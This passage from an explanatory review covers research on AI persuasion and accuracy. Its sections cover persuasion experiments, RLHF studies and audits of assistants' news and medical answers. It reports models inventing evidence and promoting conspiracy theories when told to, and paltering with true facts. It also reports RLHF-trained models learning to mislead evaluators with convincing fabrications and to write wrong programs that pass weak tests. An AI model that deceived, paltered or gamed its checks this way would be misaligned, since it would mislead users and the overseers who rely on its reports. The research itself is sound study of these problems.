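| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | About 3 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | About 5 | −4.1 points |

The debaters' numbers of claims follow from the researchers' report that coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%.

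Slowing the AI removed all of its advantage over the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. This suggests that the loss of information mattered most, although the restriction also shortened messages and made participants wait longer.

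Across all 13 conditions in the first two experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect. But claim density cannot be the whole explanation, because the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters without being more persuasive.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, each extra claim adds less than the one before. The unrestricted AI made about 25 more claims than the slowed AI and gained 4.2 more points, or 0.17 points per extra claim. If the pattern continued, it would have to triple its claims again, to more than 110, to gain another 4.2 points.

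Researchers do not know why extra claims persuade. Each claim might make the case a little stronger, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong argument, so that they don't need to evaluate each one. They would struggle to check every claim anyway, since looking up 37 of them would take far longer than the median conversation of 14 minutes.

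### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation on average, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The same prompt reduced GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

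The researchers also selected the 500 conversations in which they expected the combination of model, prompt and training to be most persuasive. These contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. Each therefore contained roughly seven false claims on average instead of one, but also about 16 true claims instead of five.

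Persuasion and accuracy did not always move in opposite directions. When the researchers trained models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion hardly changed. (Training a model on people's approval raises separate questions about accuracy.)

An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned that although the research found more inaccurate information as persuasive power rose, it did not find that inaccurate information was more persuasive.

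People often treat three separate findings as one: that false claims go unnoticed, that they persuade as well as true claims, and that they persuade better than true claims. Someone could fail to notice that Velorin's nausea figure is wrong without becoming any keener on the drug. The figure could also make them keener, but no more than a true claim about symptom scores would.

### Whether false claims persuade better

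Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the last idea by comparing the average results of their experimental conditions. In simplified form, they estimated

change in opinion = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims).

Each accurate claim adds b to the change in opinion, while each inaccurate claim adds b + c because it counts in both terms. If false claims persuade better than true ones, c should be positive, but the researchers did not find a significant positive c in any of their experiments.

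The analysis does not find any extra benefit from a claim being false, but the false claims may still have had an effect. If c is zero, a false claim adds b, as much as a true one.

The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. The model was 0.7 points less persuasive than when it was told to use information in the normal way, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims.

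The 2026 experiments support the more modest idea that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims in each condition explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%, as one would expect if the false claims were also changing people's minds.

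These are still correlations, because the researchers did not control when the models made false claims. The models may have made them mainly on issues where they had few good facts to offer. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people the same argument with either a true or a false version of one claim, chosen at random.

### Whether people notice

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05), with each measure accounting for only 0.25% of the variation in the other. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

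This is good evidence that people's general suspicion did not track accuracy, but weaker evidence about whether they noticed individual errors. A person who spots one wrong figure among 37 claims may consider it an honest mistake and still give their partner a low score for lying. A better test would ask people to mark the claims they thought were false. The same is true of Nahar and colleagues' experiments, which used ratings of whole answers.

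### How long the effects last

The effects of these conversations on people's opinions mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the 2026 political experiments rated the same issues again. The effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval: 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

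Both follow-ups measured opinions on policies, not memory of particular claims. Someone could return to their old opinion of a policy and still believe a false statistic they heard while discussing it.

### Arguing for something false

These experiments cannot show how often people ended up with a false belief, because most political opinions are neither true nor false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used conspiracy theories instead, and a fact-checking program rated 91% of them false.

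Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again. The studies had no control group because, in earlier experiments, chatting about something unrelated had hardly changed such beliefs. In the first two studies, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
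|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered belief, on average. In the first study, however, large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. When the model argued against their theory, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

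Participants in the first two studies also thought the model's arguments were stronger and contained more new information when it argued for the theory, even though more of its claims were false in that case. They may have liked hearing support for an idea they found partly credible. In an analysis of all four studies, however, the model that argued against the theory received better overall ratings, so the evidence is mixed.

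The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second model rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Ordinary users get no such warning when an answer is wrong, and rebutting false claims does little to help if the answer misled them with true ones.

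#### What people already know

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026) used questions that many people could already answer. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

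When Claude argued for the right answer, participants chose it 89% of the time, and when it argued for a wrong one, they chose that answer 46% of the time. Part of this gap exists because people tended to choose the right answer even without persuasion; those who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Compared with that group, participants were 12.2 percentage points more accurate when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points less accurate when it argued for a wrong one.

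These two changes are also hard to compare directly, because there were more correct answers to spoil than wrong answers to fix. Claude's truthful arguments eliminated about 41% of the errors that people would have made alone (12.2 of 29.8 percentage points), while its deceptive arguments eliminated about 22% of the correct answers (15.1 of 70.2). A second experiment with the model DeepSeek v3 gave similar figures of 34% and 23%. By this measure, truthful arguments had the larger effect in both experiments.

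This fits the results of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. They chose unsure participants, and Jones and colleagues had found that arguments for the truth worked better only when people were already confident.

Participants also became harder to fool as the quiz went on. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of people it persuaded fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for others. These participants may have been more knowledgeable or sceptical to begin with, but the pattern suggests that people who recognise one bad argument from Claude trust its later advice less.

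### Telling the model to be accurate

In their third study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues removed the permission to invent evidence and told GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. These changes reduced the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, but left the model's ability to argue against conspiracy theories nearly intact. Because the study changed both parts of the prompt at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the instruction to be truthful. The study also had no separate preregistration.

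In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for part of the reduction.

When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as without the instruction, producing a rise of about 7.6 points. So roughly three of the seven points lost came from conversations in which it failed to argue for the theory, and the other four came from weaker arguments. This split is approximate because the model may have been more willing to defend the more plausible theories.

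The instruction is an easy safeguard for a company that wants its assistant to be accurate. It does not protect against someone who writes their own prompt to spread a falsehood, unless the model itself resists. In their fourth study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether four newer models would resist, again allowing them to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory as told | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief |
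|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even though its prompt told it to argue for it. A model can therefore have this safeguard built in, but the other three did not. Among those three, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. The three models differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of false claims, but it does not support the idea that false claims persuade better.

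Instructing a model to be accurate does not guarantee accuracy, either. In a commentary on experiments in which models tried to influence voters, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, in all three countries studied, the models in those experiments were more likely to produce misinformation when they supported candidates or positions on the right.

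### What accurate claims can still do

Even with the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Its remaining false claims seem too few to explain this increase. Conversations contained an average of about 12 concrete, checkable claims, and 5.9% of these were false, or less than one per conversation.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy in each of the first three studies. Belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points, close to the averages for all conversations in those studies. They conclude that the model appears to have paltered, or misled people with true statements. It could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out the context needed to understand them, or place true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion.

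This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the accuracy scores without measuring how much context each conversation left out. Conversations with very accurate claims may also have been about more believable theories, for which the model had better evidence.

Some of the 4.6 points may have come from bad reasoning stated openly rather than from the selection of facts, because the accuracy scores covered only concrete factual claims and excluded inferences and vague generalities. Suppose a model correctly reports that Velorin's sponsor changed the main outcome after seeing the data, then adds that the company must be hiding something. The scoring program would score the first statement as true and could ignore the second as an inference, which would give a half-truth a perfect accuracy score.

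A persuader can succeed just by choosing which true facts to share, as a game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows. The persuader tries to make another player choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, such as faster development of AI, and the other player does not know four of the nine. If they learn two particular effects, they should choose the persuader's proposal, but if they learn all four, they should choose a different one. The persuader can therefore win by truthfully revealing those two and withholding the rest.

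When the other player was a program that made only rational choices, OpenAI's model o3 won 65% of games in which it could see what the program knew and wanted, while human persuaders won 22%. When the persuaders had to ask for this information, o3 won only 6% and people won 29%. The model was good at choosing facts for this listener when it could see what the listener knew and wanted, but poor at finding that out by asking.

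o3 needed that skill less with human listeners. In a second experiment, people replaced the program and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit preferences the researchers had assigned them. Without being shown what these players knew or wanted, o3 won 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders. People may have volunteered more information than the program did or responded to persuasive wording, so selection may not explain all of o3's success with them.

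## Experiments that train models on human approval

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told models to change people's minds. Developers of ordinary assistants don't give that instruction, but they train their models partly on people's approval, which could unintentionally reward convincing errors.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how much raters would like an answer. They then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage because asking people to judge every practice answer would cost too much.

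### The selection argument

A rater who misses an error cannot mark an answer down for it. Training should therefore remove the errors that raters notice and leave the ones they miss. The argument has four premises:

1. The model makes some errors that raters notice and others that they miss.
2. The reward model gives higher scores to the errors that raters miss.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more common.
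4. Errors that get past the raters also get past users.

Nahar and colleagues' experiments support the first premise, since readers rated answers with minor errors above answers with major ones. The third premise follows largely from mathematics. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a type of answer becomes more common exactly when its average multiplier is higher than the average for all other answers.

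Suppose a model writes three kinds of Velorin summary, the reward is the share of raters who approve, and β is 5.

| Summary | Share before training | Reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 1.0 | 83% |
| Wrong nausea figure (Version A) | 20% | 0.9 | 17% |
| Universal cure (Version D) | 20% | 0.1 | 0.3% |

Training has cut the share of summaries that contain an error from 40% to 17%, but almost all of the remaining errors are the kind that raters seldom notice. If raters never noticed the wrong nausea figure, summaries containing it would earn a reward of 1.0, and their share would rise from 20% to 25%. In this example, training on approval always makes subtle errors a larger share of all errors, but it makes them more common overall only if raters almost never notice them.

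Shapira and colleagues tested the second and third premises for one kind of error, agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several new answers to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, the model agreed with users more often. On the other questions, the same procedure made it agree less. These results fit the theory well, but they don't cover errors that the user did not suggest, such as a wrong nausea figure.

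### More approval without more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the fourth premise with real people. They trained two models of about seven billion parameters each, small even at the time. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer to a question against the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more when they judged correctly, and nobody told them whether an output came from before or after training.

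| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

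The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three settings. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

Wen and colleagues also read the arguments to see how training had changed them. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, such arguments were more consistent, and their reasoning errors were subtler. The model invented evidence before and after training, but the early inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later ones included convincing statistics. The model also got better at picking real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer.

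The programs changed in a similar way. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the version from before training. The later program was also harder to read.

This matches the selection argument's prediction, since the flaws that disappeared were the ones evaluators could catch without knowing the answer. However, the researchers based these descriptions on selected examples and did not count how often each kind of flaw occurred.

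#### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The program cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

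Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the reward model based on ordinary users' preferences. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text explains most of the difference. They did not rerun the other two settings or recruit human evaluators. The programming task had the same fault to a lesser degree, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

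*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that cutting long texts short is common outside the richest laboratories, and say they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect, because a developer would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about. It does not invalidate the result with human evaluators, who could see the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge that could not see it. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when raters cannot check the facts, though not of how often that is the case.

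### The Bullshit Index

Training on approval could also teach a model to palter, which many executives in Rogers and colleagues' surveys admitted doing. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop. The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean speech made without regard for whether it is true.

In each scenario, a customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices of three options, while the assistant has a list of their features. The assistants came from an earlier experiment, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the human feedback by playing the customers and giving the ratings.

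After training, one of the assistants, based on Llama-3-8B, was much more likely to claim that the cheapest product had the feature. When its list did not show whether the product had the feature, the assistant made this claim 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

The Bullshit Index measures how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. To estimate a belief, the researchers ask the model a separate multiple-choice question about a statement and record the probability, p, that it gives to "true". The claim, y, is 1 if the model told the customer that the statement was true and 0 if it said it was false. The index is

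BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (mean p when y = 1 − mean p when y = 0) / (standard deviation of p) × √(q(1 − q)),

and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. The quantity r is a correlation, so it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that a model gives four statements about Velorin probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| What the model claims about the four statements | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
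| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, false, true | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| True, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The index rose by 0.285 after training (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). The model's claims now matched its answers to the private questions less closely, so ignorance alone is unlikely to explain its false claims.

#### What the index shows about intent

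A high index does not show that a model intends to deceive anyone. A model that learned to write "yes" because customers liked it would get the same score as one that planned to mislead them. The consistent liar in the last row gets the same low score as an honest model, so Liang and colleagues also check whether r is positive or negative. The index is undefined for a model that claims everything is true, because there are no "false" claims to compare.

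The results also depend heavily on how belief is measured. The probability of one word in a multiple-choice answer may not match whatever guides the model when it writes to a customer, as the researchers acknowledge. The correlation is also unreliable when a model's beliefs hardly vary. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but its formula gives an index of 0.52 for that correlation.

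The main problem with using the index to detect narrative distortion is that it covers only explicit claims. A model that writes Version C, which leaves out the deaths, can score close to 0 if every sentence matches the model's beliefs.

#### Four kinds of misleading language

To cover such cases, Liang and colleagues used the model o3-mini to label four kinds of misleading language in answers. All four became more common after training, in the shop and in two other sets of questions.

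| Category | Meaning | Increase in the shop | Increase across 100 assistant roles | Increase on political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

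In one example, a customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant correctly recommended one for $302. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 vacuum that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that its list did not specify whether that vacuum had a HEPA filter.

Paltering also became more harmful to customers. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, up to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. Paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 points before training and 0.89 afterwards, when the drop was larger than for unverified claims. But paltering increased much less outside the shop, so the results do not show that approval training makes it this common in general.

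The labels are also uncertain. In a validation study with 1,200 people, ten people judged each of 30 answers for each category. They agreed only slightly better than chance on paltering (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model's labels matched the majority 70% of the time for paltering and 90% for unverified claims. The match was perfect on the easy cases, where at least 80% of people agreed.

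Low agreement on paltering is unsurprising because participants saw only the conversation and could not check what the assistant had left out. In a second study, 300 people read the model's reasons first, and 92% of their judgments on paltering agreed with the model's. This is weaker evidence, since the reasons may have swayed them. Random labelling errors are unlikely to have produced the large increase in the shop, but a judge that mislabels enthusiasm as paltering could have produced part of it.

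### Feedback after the outcome

The *RLHS* experiment also tested its two assistants on 200 real people. One assistant had learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer saw how the purchase turned out.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
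| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants equally until they found out what they had bought. This supports the selection argument more directly than the labels do, because it shows that immediate approval can fail to distinguish good advice from bad. However, the study used only ten shopping scenarios, and unlike these shoppers, someone who reads a summary of a drug trial may never learn the outcome of relying on it.

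### Checkable rewards and stronger raters

One reply to the selection argument is that developers now rely less on hurried human raters. They can use checkable rewards, such as tests that a program must pass, or have a strong AI model judge the answers.

Wen and colleagues' results partly support this reply. When they rewarded models for true correctness, accuracy improved and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. But a checkable reward helps only to the extent that the check is complete. The programming reward in their main experiment was also checkable, but it consisted of two simple tests, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed such tests.

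Complete checks are harder to build for prose. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) suggests that the training of reasoning models has focused mainly on maths and code and has often overlooked factual accuracy. It also notes that one method for verifying long answers can take several minutes per answer.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) developed a faster check in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A program retrieves documents, and a language model looks for contradictions between them and the answer. The answer earns 1 if the model finds none and 0 otherwise, so Versions A and D would both earn 0. The researchers compared this reward with two others on the model Qwen3-8B.

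| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | Score on a test of general answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| AI judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Score based on the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions in the whole answer | 37.5% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims stayed almost the same (8.8 and 8.6). This is good evidence that rewarding verified accuracy reduces errors.

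The result for the AI judge suggests that replacing human raters with a model is not enough. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Better procedures may help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports progress in training with AI feedback.

Version C would get full marks on even a reliable check for contradictions, because leaving out the deaths contradicts nothing. Training with such a check can also encourage omission, since a shorter answer has fewer chances to be wrong. Chen and colleagues' model learned to write short, uninformative answers when the penalty for changing its behaviour was weak. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to prevent it by also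 rewarding coverage of the relevant facts.

The selection argument also applies to automatic checks, because the errors that survive are the ones the check misses. These errors will be rarer, and rarity alone makes readers less likely to catch them, but they are not necessarily the ones people find hardest to see. Researchers could test whether they are harder to see by collecting false claims from a model before and after training, placing them in the same surrounding text and comparing how often readers notice them.

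## Audits of assistants in use

In the experiments, researchers chose the errors, asked models to make them or trained models in ways that produced them. Audits count the errors in answers to ordinary requests, so they better estimate how often errors occur. The most informative audits count missing context, overstated findings and unsupported citations separately from false statements.

### News answers

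For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. At the time, ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not choose them to be difficult.

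A total of 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. On each criterion, they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or say that they didn't know. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor mistakes that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant mistakes that could. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts for each assistant.

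| Criterion | What the journalists checked | Significant issues | Some issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the facts are right | 17% | 31% |
| Quotes (answers with direct quotes only) | Whether quotes match the cited source | 12% | 28% |
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources support the claims | 31% | 25% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer makes clear which is which | 6% | 17% |
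| Added opinion (answers that used the broadcaster's content only) | Whether the answer adds a slant that the source lacks | 6% | 14% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer | 14% | 31% |

The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Their headline figure for inaccuracy, 20%, combines factual mistakes with misquotations.

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants combined. Each question began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU and BBC suspect that the request encouraged this, so the rate may be lower for people who don't include one.

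Some of the faults closely resemble those in the Velorin summaries. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The numbers came from the source, but the answer misleads by omission, as Version C does. It leaves out that scientists had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 events in detail. A reader would conclude that climate change intensified 11% of the events, when the figure for those studied was 86%.

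In another answer, ChatGPT said that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. But the new investigation began during the appeal. This is the same kind of mistake as in Version B, except that ChatGPT stated the wrong order outright. Copilot made a much more obvious error when it named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died in April.

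The last two mistakes count the same in the accuracy score, so we cannot tell from the audit what share of inaccuracies a reader could catch without looking anything up.

It is also unclear how consistently the journalists applied the criteria. They received detailed guidance and examples, but the published method includes no figure for how often two of them agreed about the same answer. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the EBU and BBC think differences in interpretation explain some of this. Project teams rechecked every significant issue the journalists had reported, which would remove false alarms but would not find problems the journalists had missed.

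The broadcasters were judging how other companies' products treated their own work, and they used the results to argue for more control over that work. Their judgments of borderline cases should therefore be treated with some caution, though the published examples are easy to check.

NPR, one of the participating broadcasters, later ran a different test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They built questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The results are encouraging for falsehoods that fact-checkers already know, but they provide little evidence about missing context in answers to ordinary questions.

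### Summaries of scientific studies

A summary can report a study's numbers correctly and still overstate its findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for this problem. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it had at least one of three features, illustrated here with Velorin.

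| Feature | Restricted version | Generalised version |
|---|---|---|
| A statement about a whole category | "The 300 patients who took Velorin had better symptom scores" | "Heart failure patients do better on Velorin" |
| Present tense | "Velorin was more effective than the placebo" | "Velorin is more effective than the placebo" |
| Advice | "Symptoms improved more on Velorin" | "Doctors should consider Velorin" |

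Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher coded 100 of them without knowing where each came from. Their agreement was high, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95. People had agreed far less about paltering in Liang and colleagues' validation study, probably because a verb tense is easier to recognise than a misleading implication.

This method also catches harmless changes. One summary counted as generalised because it said that coffee "does not" significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat, where the original said that it "did not". Peters and Chin-Yee argue, reasonably, that a summary should keep to the scope of the original even if a broader conclusion is justified. But they did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, so their rates do not measure how often the summaries made false claims.

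#### Asking for accuracy

Among 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20% contained a generalised conclusion. Such conclusions were more common in the models' summaries of these abstracts, and telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies usually made them more common still.

| Model | Generalised conclusions, plain request | Generalised conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
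| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across the models, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of something more often when they try not to, but did not test that explanation. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a demand for accuracy did reduce false claims. The two results are compatible, since a model can avoid false statements and still write "Velorin is effective" where the record has "was effective".

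Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, helped more. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at the lowest temperature than at a typical one. Many chatbots don't let users change this setting.

#### Comparison with human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained such a conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would, or a little over twice as many.

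The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. But specialists wrote these summaries for other doctors, and university press offices might do worse.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of their models in March 2025, so their rates may not apply to the assistants of late 2026. AI researchers often overlook such limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts on AI evaluations generalize findings about particular models to AI as a whole.

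### Medical advice and notes

To count omissions, coders have to decide what a complete answer would contain. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, did this in advance for 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test, by how much good or harm they would do. An answer could go wrong by recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one. The panel's ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

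The main results cover 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources, all tested in May and June 2026. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

These figures describe potential harm to a patient whose doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing. A competent doctor would supply some of the missing steps. Brevity may also explain some omissions, since encouraging complete answers in the prompt improved the general models' results, although it worsened the clinical tools'. Even so, an audit limited to false or harmful statements would have missed most of the severe errors.

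Wu and colleagues also gave cases to 101 generalist doctors, who did better when they had access to GPT-5.4. But the doctors often left out the model's valuable recommendations, so an omission in the final plan can come from the doctor as well as the assistant.

#### Notes and summaries in hospitals

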